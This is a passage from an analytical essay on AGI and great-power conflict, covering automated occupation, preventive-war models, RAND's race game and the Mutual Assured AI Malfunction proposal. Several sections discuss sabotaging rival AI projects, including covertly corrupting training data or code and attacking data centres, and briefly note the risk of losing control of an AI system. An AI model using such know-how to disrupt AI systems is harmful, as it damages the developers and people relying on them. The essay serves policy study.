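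Neither war shows exactly what a sole nuclear power could do. Washington was trying to support friendly governments rather than extract wealth, and it accepted limits on violence that Liberman's ruthless occupiers did not. Its enemies also found refuge or got supplies abroad. The Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, and a sole nuclear power could threaten such suppliers with much less risk.

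### Occupation by machines

AGI could make it much easier to occupy a country. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives a rough minimum of 20 troops or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Mexico has about 130 million people, so an occupier would need 2.6 million, about twice the number of Americans on active military duty. Robots could fill many of those posts without needing pay or rest. AI could also search phone records and camera footage to identify members of the resistance, which American soldiers never managed to do reliably in Vietnam.

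*AGI and War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that conquest would also become more rewarding. Most of what a country produces today comes from its people, and a conqueror can seize property much more easily than it can make people work well. The United States therefore gains more by trading with Mexico than by occupying it. If machines could do nearly all the work, human labour would lose most of its value, and land, minerals and other property would be worth relatively more.

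The table shows the earlier calculation with both changes made. The leader still has a 95 percent chance of winning, and the war still costs it 5. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Scenario | Value captured | Cost of occupation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human economy, human soldiers | 20 | 30 | −16 |
| Human economy, robot soldiers | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Automated economy, human soldiers | 70 | 30 | 31.5 |
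| Automated economy, robot soldiers | 70 | 10 | 51.5 |

Conquest is worthwhile only if it gains the leader more than peaceful trade would. If the leader could earn 40 by trading with the target and would lose that 40 by invading, conquest would be the better choice only in the last row, and by just 11.5. A leader with cheap robots could also mine poorer deposits at home or buy minerals from whichever country offered the best price.

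The argument that a sole nuclear power could gain from annexing territory is strongest for resources in the ground, such as lithium, because a retreating government cannot take them with it. It is weaker for chip factories and data centres, which the defenders could destroy within hours. With small drones and open AI models, a resistance could also attack power lines and railways at low cost, and the occupier would have to guard all of them.

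An automated occupier might not try to govern the population. It could fence off mines, ports and power stations and leave the cities alone, which would need far fewer troops than the manual's ratio implies. If its machines did all the work, the inhabitants would lose an important source of bargaining power that people had under past occupiers, who needed local workers and so were vulnerable to strikes and slow work.

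### Norms and domestic limits

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other's territory, and other countries have sometimes enforced the rule. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. No coalition could safely do that to a sole nuclear power. Other states could refuse to recognize an annexation and restrict trade, but this would do little harm if the nuclear power produced most of what it needed.

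The limits would therefore have to come mainly from inside the leading state. A democracy that annexed a large country would have to decide whether its new subjects could vote, a choice an authoritarian government would not face. If the United States annexed Mexico and gave everyone equal citizenship, former Mexicans would make up more than a quarter of the population and could decide elections. If it denied them the vote, it would govern 130 million people without their consent, and many Americans would object.

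Democratic governments also have to persuade their citizens to fight. More than 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, and those deaths helped turn the public against the war. Conquest by robots would kill few of the conqueror's citizens and need few soldiers who might refuse an order, so a president or general secretary who wanted to annex a neighbour would have fewer people to convince.

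## Would rivals attack before the leader pulled away?

A leader would need several years to develop the means to disarm its rivals, who would still have their nuclear weapons during that time. If they expected to lose those weapons, they might attack while they still could. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop the leader from becoming stronger, rather than a preemptive one, which answers a strike that seems imminent.

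### Why a promise might not be enough

War destroys things the two sides could have kept, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that one reason governments sometimes fail to reach a settlement is that it may depend on a promise one side will later have good reason to break. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war in this way even when each government knows exactly how strong the other is.

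Suppose two equally strong states share something worth 100, and one of them will soon be strong enough to take nearly all of it. The rising state can offer the other 60 today, or even the full 100, but it cannot bind itself to offer as much in ten years. The declining state may therefore prefer an even chance of winning a war now. Many historians think this reasoning influenced Germany in 1914, when its generals expected Russia's army and railways to be much stronger by 1917. Bertrand Russell argued similarly for confronting the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

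An American president could promise that the United States would never use AGI to overthrow another government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why rivals might not believe this. A state can usually make a promise more credible by staking money or its reputation on it, but a penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AGI had made many times richer. American voters who benefited from a broken promise to an adversary might not punish the president for it. The government's intentions could also change, because someone else won an election or because the same people became more ambitious once they had so much power.

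Patell and Guest think reassurance could work, because rivals may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it against them. If China gave each of these three possibilities a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see a 12.5 percent chance of the United States using such an advantage against it. A modest American gesture might then be enough to prevent a war. Rivals who expected to eventually catch up would need to trust American reassurances only until they did.

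### When would attacking make sense?

In a simple version of Powell's argument, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. The declining state has a chance *p*₁ of winning a war now and *p*₂ of winning one later. War lowers its payoff by *c* per period, and the winner keeps everything from then on. The state gives the next period a weight of δ relative to this one.

If it fights now, it can expect *p*₁ − *c* in every period. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in this period is everything, which is worth 1. After that, it gets only what it could have won by fighting later, or nothing if fighting would have left it worse off. Adding up all the periods, it should fight if

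(*p*₁ − *c*) − δ·max(0, *p*₂ − *c*) > 1 − δ

Suppose the leader's AGI will reduce a rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.05, and δ is 0.9. The right side is then 0.1, and the result depends on the cost of war.

| Cost of war per period | Left side | Total value of fighting now | Most that waiting could be worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
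| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |
| 0.60 | −0.10 | −1 | 1 | Wait |

The rival should attack if the harm it would suffer from war is less than 0.4 per period. If the harm is 0.45, it should wait, even though it expects to lose everything in dispute from the next period onwards.

The risk of nuclear retaliation can easily push the expected damage to the rival above 0.4. Suppose a conventional war would do the rival 0.1 of damage, and a nuclear war would do a further 3, because the cities it would lose are worth three times what is in dispute. The rival should then attack only if it thinks the chance of nuclear war is below 10 percent. If a nuclear war would do a further 30, the limit is 1 percent.

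The rival's own nuclear weapons also give it less reason to attack. The formula assumes that a state which can no longer win a war loses everything, but a state with a working nuclear deterrent does not. If the rival's arsenal guaranteed it 0.4 in every later period, the left side would be only 0.04 even if war did little damage, so the rival should wait. A government that agrees with Fearon that its arsenal will survive therefore has much less reason to start a war than one that agrees with Aschenbrenner. War would become more likely if many governments came to believe that AGI would create a nuclear monopoly.

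### What RAND's study of preventive war found

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's final version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

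The study uses four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the final version.

**The expected shift in power.** A state has the strongest reason to attack when it expects a large, fast and lasting shift in power against it. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up. In the formula, if the rival's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.45 in the next period, rather than to 0.05, the left side is 0.085, so the rival should wait even if war costs only 0.1.

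A bombing campaign that stops the leader for good is worth much more than one that delays it for six months. The formula assumes that the winner never has to fight again, so it overstates the value of an attack that would have to be repeated.

The risks of attacking include retaliation by the leading state and the chance that a limited strike turns into a general war. An attack that starts a nuclear war could destroy the government that ordered it, which is the outcome that government was trying to avoid.

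A rival is more likely to attack if conflict looks inevitable, because a government that expects the leader to attack it or make intolerable demands loses less by fighting now. Britain could not have stopped the American nuclear monopoly in 1945, but it also had little reason to want to, because it did not expect the United States to attack it. China and Russia trust American intentions much less.

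Burdette and Demelash find the danger of war greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first. Leaders might then go to war if they also thought force could stop a rival from gaining these advantages without causing a general war. A government would have to believe all these things at once, which helps explain why they consider war unlikely. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war is, with Burdette's work at the low end and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

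An attack to preserve a monopoly is a greater risk than an attack to prevent one, so the leader could be the one to start the war. Suppose a state with AGI has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.5 chance once its rival also has AGI. The formula implies that it should attack if war costs less than 0.8 per period, twice the limit for the weaker rival in the earlier example. It would also know what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to stop the first AGI would have to guess. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking, so a strong incentive does not guarantee a war.

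American analysts have started to discuss how the United States could keep China from getting AGI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. It recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless. Planning an exercise is far from ordering an attack, but Stokes's report might make conflict look more inevitable to Chinese officials who read it.

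### Acting on incomplete evidence

A government considering a preventive attack would rarely know how close its rival was to AGI. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study power shifts that a state chooses to bring about, for example by building a new weapon. If its rival can see the programme clearly, the threat of a preventive attack should deter the state from starting it, so neither side has to fight. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on weak evidence.

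Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. Their model also implies that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely a state is to launch them against a country that is not arming. Better weapons for destroying data centres could therefore lead to more attacks on data centres that pose no threat.

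AI fits the dangerous version of this model quite well. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design submarine detectors. The threat of attack may also deter AI development less than it would deter a bomb programme, because companies have strong commercial reasons to build better AI even if their government has no plan to disarm anyone.

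Uncertainty about AGI's effects can lead a rival to attack or to wait, depending on how much it expects to lose from war. Suppose the rival thinks there is some chance that AGI will reduce its prospects from 0.5 to 0.05, and otherwise expects the two sides to stay equal. If its losses from war would be 0.1 per period, it should attack once it puts that chance above about 17 percent. If they would be 0.35, it should wait until it puts the chance at about 63 percent. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty can strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks, and this example helps explain how it could do either.

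### What leaders believe

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, a government could still attack because it thought its rival would soon be capable of one. Miles Brundage makes a similar point in the same volume.

Governments could also be wrong about who controls the technology. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Beijing might therefore see a breakthrough at a commercial laboratory as a new American weapon, even if the Pentagon had no access to it.

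Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because governments would understand the risks in the same way. Transparency would probably help, since Debs and Monteiro find that clear information prevents wars. Speed is harder to defend because, although it would leave less time for misunderstanding, Burdette and Demelash find that expecting rapid change makes states more likely to attack.

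Rendall and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for peace, that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The researchers find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

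If Chinese leaders ignored warnings about superintelligence for years and were then alarmed by clear evidence of an American breakthrough, they would have little time to check the intelligence or negotiate. At present, American leaders seem more convinced than Chinese leaders that AI will decide which country dominates. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. CNAS likewise finds that AGI is becoming more important in Chinese policy but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. China has a strong reason to fear an American lead, but its leaders may not yet believe in the danger enough to act on it.

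### What happened when states considered attacking nuclear programmes

No state has gone to war to stop a rival's AGI, but several have had to decide whether to bomb a rival's nuclear programme.

**China, 1963–1964.** President Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China so much that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. A State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much and China could rebuild its facilities within a few years of a strike.

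China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so they had misunderstood the programme the United States was considering bombing. Kennedy had wrongly treated a dangerous conflict with a nuclear-armed China as close to inevitable. Less than eight years after the test, President Nixon was in Beijing, seeking better relations with China partly to put pressure on the Soviet Union.

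**Iraq, 1981.** On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating, so Iraq never got plutonium from it. But Saddam Hussein responded by greatly expanding a secret effort to enrich uranium. The Gulf War of 1991 interrupted that effort, and inspectors then uncovered and dismantled it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Israeli attack made Iraq more determined to get a bomb. The raid may still have gained Israel time, since nobody knows how quickly Iraq would have moved if it had kept the reactor.

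Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor in Syria that Syria is not known to have rebuilt.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's declared uranium-enrichment plants. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* adds that the attacks probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges then enriching uranium, along with Iran's only plant for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use.

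The attackers could not destroy everything. According to the same assessment, Iran also had nearly 4,000 idle centrifuges and may be able to salvage some of them. About 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further, probably lies largely intact beneath the ruins at Isfahan. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists, but Iran has probably trained many others.

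The bombing also made the programme harder to monitor. Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iranian sites almost every day. Iran has not let them back into the bombed ones. The inspectors had planned to visit the remaining enrichment plant, near Isfahan, on the day the bombing started. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location. Iran now argues that it does not have to accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

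On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The day before, according to The Straits Times' *What we know about Iran’s nuclear programme*, inspectors had reported regular, unexplained activity at the bombed enrichment sites. Debs and Monteiro's argument predicts that attackers will sometimes act on such ambiguous evidence. Heavy fighting eased in April, but there was still no settlement by November. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* puts the death toll at 8,000 or more. Iran is not known to have built a bomb, so the two campaigns may have delayed its programme, but they have not convinced the attackers that it is over.

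### Could force destroy an AI programme?

Data centres are easier to hit than many of Iran's nuclear sites. They are large buildings above ground with conspicuous power and cooling equipment, whereas Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Those sites were close to Iran. China would find it harder to reach data centres in Texas or Virginia, but it could try sabotage or smuggled drones.

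Destroying the AI itself is much harder, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that its owner can copy. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The owner could store copies in a dozen places, including military bunkers, and an attacker could never be sure it had found them all. Inspectors still cannot say where all of Iran's enriched uranium is, even though Iran cannot copy it.

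But a copy of an AGI is useless without chips to run it, so chips are the best target, as centrifuges were in Iran. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. China would have to destroy about 94 percent of it to make the two countries equal, and the United States could start replacing its losses at once.

An attack could help a rival without making the two sides equal. If the leader needed 12 months to reach AGI with all its chips, and progress were proportional to computing power, losing half of them would add another 12 months. That delay is longer than most estimates of the current American lead over China. China might catch up if its data centres were still working, but the United States would have a strong reason to destroy them in return. Hendrycks and colleagues base their idea of mutual sabotage on the vulnerability of both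 sides' data centres.

The leader could also make its data centres harder to destroy by dispersing and hardening them, as Burdette and Demelash suggest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops a strategy around such resilience. An attack might also unite the leader's companies, government and public behind a wartime AI programme. Iraq's response to the bombing of Osirak suggests this is a serious risk for the attacker, and the United States could spend far more on such a programme than Iraq could.

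Cyberattacks and sabotage would be cheaper and easier to deny. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer saves copies of a model throughout training, so it might lose only a few days' work in a crash. Subtly corrupting the training data or code could do more harm, because the developer might not notice for months. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme.

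Mueller notes that covert attacks are hard to attribute, so threats of retaliation are less likely to deter them. The formula for an all-out war also understates their appeal, since a state whose hack fails does not usually lose everything and can try again. Preventive action is therefore much more likely to take the form of sabotage than an air raid.

Before the leader has AGI, rivals could slow its research by destroying chips, but the evidence of danger would still be weak. Once AGI has designed a new submarine detector, the leader could keep the designs even if it lost the computers that produced them. But it would still have to build the detectors and put them in the sea, where rivals could attack them. Cutting an underwater sensor cable or disabling an uncrewed satellite need not kill anyone. The attacker could also justify this more clearly than bombing a commercial data centre, because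 the equipment would be there to threaten the attacker's nuclear forces.

### Attacking a country with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed their nuclear programmes, and China had none when Kennedy and Johnson considered an attack. But the United States, the likeliest leader in AI, has thousands of warheads.

Even so, a conventional attack on a nuclear-armed country does not automatically lead to a nuclear reply. Ukraine damaged Russia's nuclear bombers in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. If a Chinese attack destroyed several American data centres and killed 20 people, an American president might find it hard to justify killing millions in return, and would more likely bomb Chinese data centres or military bases. China would then have to respond or accept a humiliating loss, and each round would increase the chance that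 one side misread the other's next move. In the earlier example, where nuclear war would add a further loss of 3, a 20 percent chance of nuclear war would be enough to make an attack a mistake.

Russia or China could also use its nuclear weapons to threaten the leader without attacking it. It might put its forces on alert, interfere with the leader's satellites, and demand that work on a disarming capability stop. Fearon's comparison of nuclear crises with auctions suggests that such a demand could work, because the threatened state would be defending its survival while the leader would only be giving up a future advantage. But the leader might think its rival was bluffing.

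During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy considered bombing the Soviet missiles but instead ordered a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. He withdrew the missiles in exchange for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles as ships carried them away. A government that demanded an end to a secret AI project would find it much harder to check that the project had stopped.

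## Is racing for the lead rational, and what could restrain the race?

Instead of bombing data centres, a government that fears a rival's AI can try to build AGI first or try to agree with the rival that neither will rush.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that somebody will build superintelligence whether or not the United States does, and that the winner will be able to dominate everyone else. He says the United States and its democratic allies should make sure they win, because nobody could remove an authoritarian government that won. He also thinks a large lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could spend part of that time on safety, while one only two months ahead would have to hurry.

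Other influential Americans made similar arguments in 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority." The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Someone with little faith in American restraint can still support racing if they think an American monopoly would be less bad than a Chinese one and that China would probably continue if the United States stopped. The weak point in this case for racing is the assumption that losing would be a disaster. If the United States still had a working nuclear deterrent after coming second, it would lose influence abroad but probably keep its independence.

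### A prize worth attacking for

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the race and argues that they make racing self-defeating. Suppose superintelligence would let the first state to build it overcome every rival's nuclear deterrent, and governments know this and put their own survival first. A government that saw a rival close to superintelligence might risk a limited war to stop it.

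Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what was at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The state might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win themselves, but then the state could not be confident of winning. Even if the state avoided war, it might lose control of the system, or the few people in charge of the system might escape democratic checks, which would undermine the case for racing to protect democracy.

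Whether racing is worth the risk of war depends on how much it improves a country's chance of coming first, how much better first is than second, and how likely and harmful a war would be. Suppose racing raises the chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, and coming first is worth 100 units more than coming second. Racing then gains the country 20 units on average. If it also adds a 4 percent chance of a war that would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 20 units, which cancels the gain.

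RAND's study of preventive war offers supporters of racing only limited reassurance. It concludes that such a war is unlikely, partly because a government would have to expect a decisive AI advantage before it attacked, but that expectation is also the main reason to race. If an American government believes the advantage would be enormous, it cannot consistently expect an equally well-informed China to give it up calmly.

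The United States could, without contradicting itself, believe that China is less well informed. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assumption, but Chinese leaders do seem less convinced than American ones that AI will decide which country dominates. The United States might therefore race for some time without provoking an attack. It would be betting that China would stay unconvinced even during an intelligence explosion, when the evidence would be hardest to miss.

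### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models the choice as a simple game. Two countries each choose between a cautious AI programme and an accelerated one, without knowing what the other will choose. One of them is certain to build AGI first. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*.

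If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for dangers such as accidents, misuse of AI and war.

When its rival is cautious, a country should accelerate if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what the country gains on average from its better chance of coming first. When its rival accelerates, the country bears *c* whether or not it accelerates, so it should always accelerate too.

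For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 24. The outcome then depends on whether the loss from the shared danger is more or less than 24.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for the faster country, 26 for the other | 44 for the faster country, −4 for the other |
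| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 40, each country prefers to be cautious as long as it expects its rival to be cautious too, so the race becomes a problem of trust. A country should then hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 60 percent (24 divided by 40). As the danger grows, the countries need less trust, but they always need some.

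This result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. Suppose one accelerating country causes harm of 40 and two cause harm of 70. A country whose rival accelerates should then stay cautious, because it would get −4 by doing so and −10 by accelerating too. A second racer probably does add danger, because each racer leaves the other less time for testing, so the pressure to race may be weaker than in the model.

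The value of coming second, *B*, matters just as much. If the loser keeps its nuclear deterrent and can copy much of the winner's technology, *B* might be 80 instead of 20. The gain from accelerating alone would then fall from 24 to 6, and even a shared cost of 10 would make mutual caution stable. Secure nuclear forces can therefore slow the race as well as prevent war.

Governments can also change course when they see what their rivals are doing, so Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds. When *c* is 10 and both countries have agreed to be cautious, a country that secretly accelerates can expect 74 if AGI arrives before its rival notices, and 50 if the rival notices first and accelerates too. Keeping the agreement is worth 60. Ignoring ordinary profits from AI along the way, cheating is the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives unnoticed is above about 42 percent.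 The two countries can therefore escape the prisoner's dilemma if they can detect cheating quickly enough.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion because it starts later, when both countries are already racing and each must decide whether to release an AGI that might not be safe. Suppose the AGI is worth 30 if it works, costs 10 to release, and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that does 200 in damage to each country. A country that releases first can expect to lose 26. A country that waits can expect to lose 40, because its rival releases an equally dangerous system and gets all the benefit. Each country therefore rushes to release its AGI, even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

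A worse disaster would not change this decision, because both countries would suffer it whichever released its AGI first. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits can expect to survive. But the result assumes that the rival will release its AGI even if the other country waits. If one country's restraint persuaded the other to wait, neither would lose anything.

### Would a faster race be safer?

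In both models, speed is a source of danger, but Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, worries more about a long period of uncertainty before AGI. A state that arms to protect itself can frighten a rival that cannot tell what the weapons are for, and AI progress is especially hard to see from outside.

Kreps thinks AGI could then reduce the uncertainty. A government could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect its own economy. If rival governments' systems produced similar forecasts, their diplomats would at least argue from similar expectations.

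In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues the opposite, though he doesn't answer Kreps by name. He notes that AI companies sometimes used to hold back new models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage fears that similar pressure on armed forces could lead to a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a fight before anyone understands what is happening.

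Brundage's evidence comes from companies, so it supports the claim that competition shortens testing better than the claim that competition leads to war. But it weakens Kreps's argument, which relies on governments being able to see their rivals' test results and computing power. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could be at a disadvantage, and a faster race would make that disadvantage more serious.

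The two also expected AGI at very different times. Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do nearly all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage's date is closer to the truth, speeding up would remove little uncertainty and leave governments hardly any time to prepare.

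Kreps's historical example also supports openness more than speed. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each often had to guess at the other's forces. Satellites that could count missiles, and the hotline that linked Washington and Moscow from 1963, helped reduce the guesswork without requiring a faster arms race.

### Are Washington and Beijing racing?

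Both countries are investing heavily in AI, but they seem to have different goals. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says that American national security circles see the race as a sprint to AGI that will end within a few years. It argues that the United States should instead prepare for a marathon, in which the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy does best.

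Chinese officials may already think more like this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. They do not foresee a moment of severe strategic disadvantage. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead.

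There is therefore plenty of evidence of intense competition over AI, but much less that both governments are racing for a decisive military advantage. This evidence is limited, because reports of official opinion would not reveal a secret programme. Mazarr also warns that attitudes could change if one dramatic advance made either side fear defeat.

An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that the race has no finish line. New weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and AI should spread even faster, so a temporary lead would bring little reward. The American nuclear monopoly, for example, lasted only four years. But the atomic bomb did not help its owner do research faster. If AGI does, history may be a poor guide to how long a lead can last.

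### How mutual sabotage would work

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states will restrain the race with threats. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw its rival bidding for AI dominance would respond in stages.

1. It would watch the rival's largest AI projects, mainly through espionage. The clearest danger sign would be thousands of AI systems designing their own successors without human researchers.
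2. It would warn the rival that the project threatened its security, and might demand inspections.
3. If the project continued, it would secretly sabotage it, for example by interfering with the training of new models.
4. If that failed, it would move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A rival that expected all this should decide that a bid for dominance was not worth attempting. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Sabotage would aim to make the project fail before it was finished, so it could deter a rival even if the rival would never find out who was responsible.

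MAIM would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting these projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They also want the two sides to discuss what would trigger sabotage, and to escalate in small steps that give the other side time to stop. Inspections could gradually replace spying and sabotage. They think MAIM has to work only for some years, until states can agree on an arrangement that is easier to verify.

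### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Everyone recognizes a nuclear strike, but Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country could approach superintelligence through many small advances, none of which would seem worth a war. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that a state that waited until AI was doing all the research might have almost no time left to act.

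Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also think vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. That comparison is too favourable to MAIM, because everyone can see a national blackout, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether AI was doing 80 percent of a laboratory's research or all of it.

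Poor visibility would also make it hard to know when to carry out the threat. Even AI developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. MIRI points out that the argument is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when sabotage is justified.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that MAIM could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side anxiously studying the other's AI programme. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also note that intelligence agencies would spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway. This is probably true, but an ambiguous report is more likely to lead to an attack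 if the government receiving it has already promised sabotage.

Sabotage might also only slow a project down, since a country could disperse, bury or rebuild its data centres, as Wildeford and Delaney note. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. In strategy exercises, Abecassis has seen players representing the United States and China sabotage each other's AI programmes, but the attacks only slowed the programmes and never stopped them. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

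Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to hide easily underground, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Protecting everything would also slow the leader down. They are probably right about the next few years. A delay could be enough for a saboteur that is only a few months behind, but it would help a country like Russia much less, because Russia is unlikely to catch up on its own.

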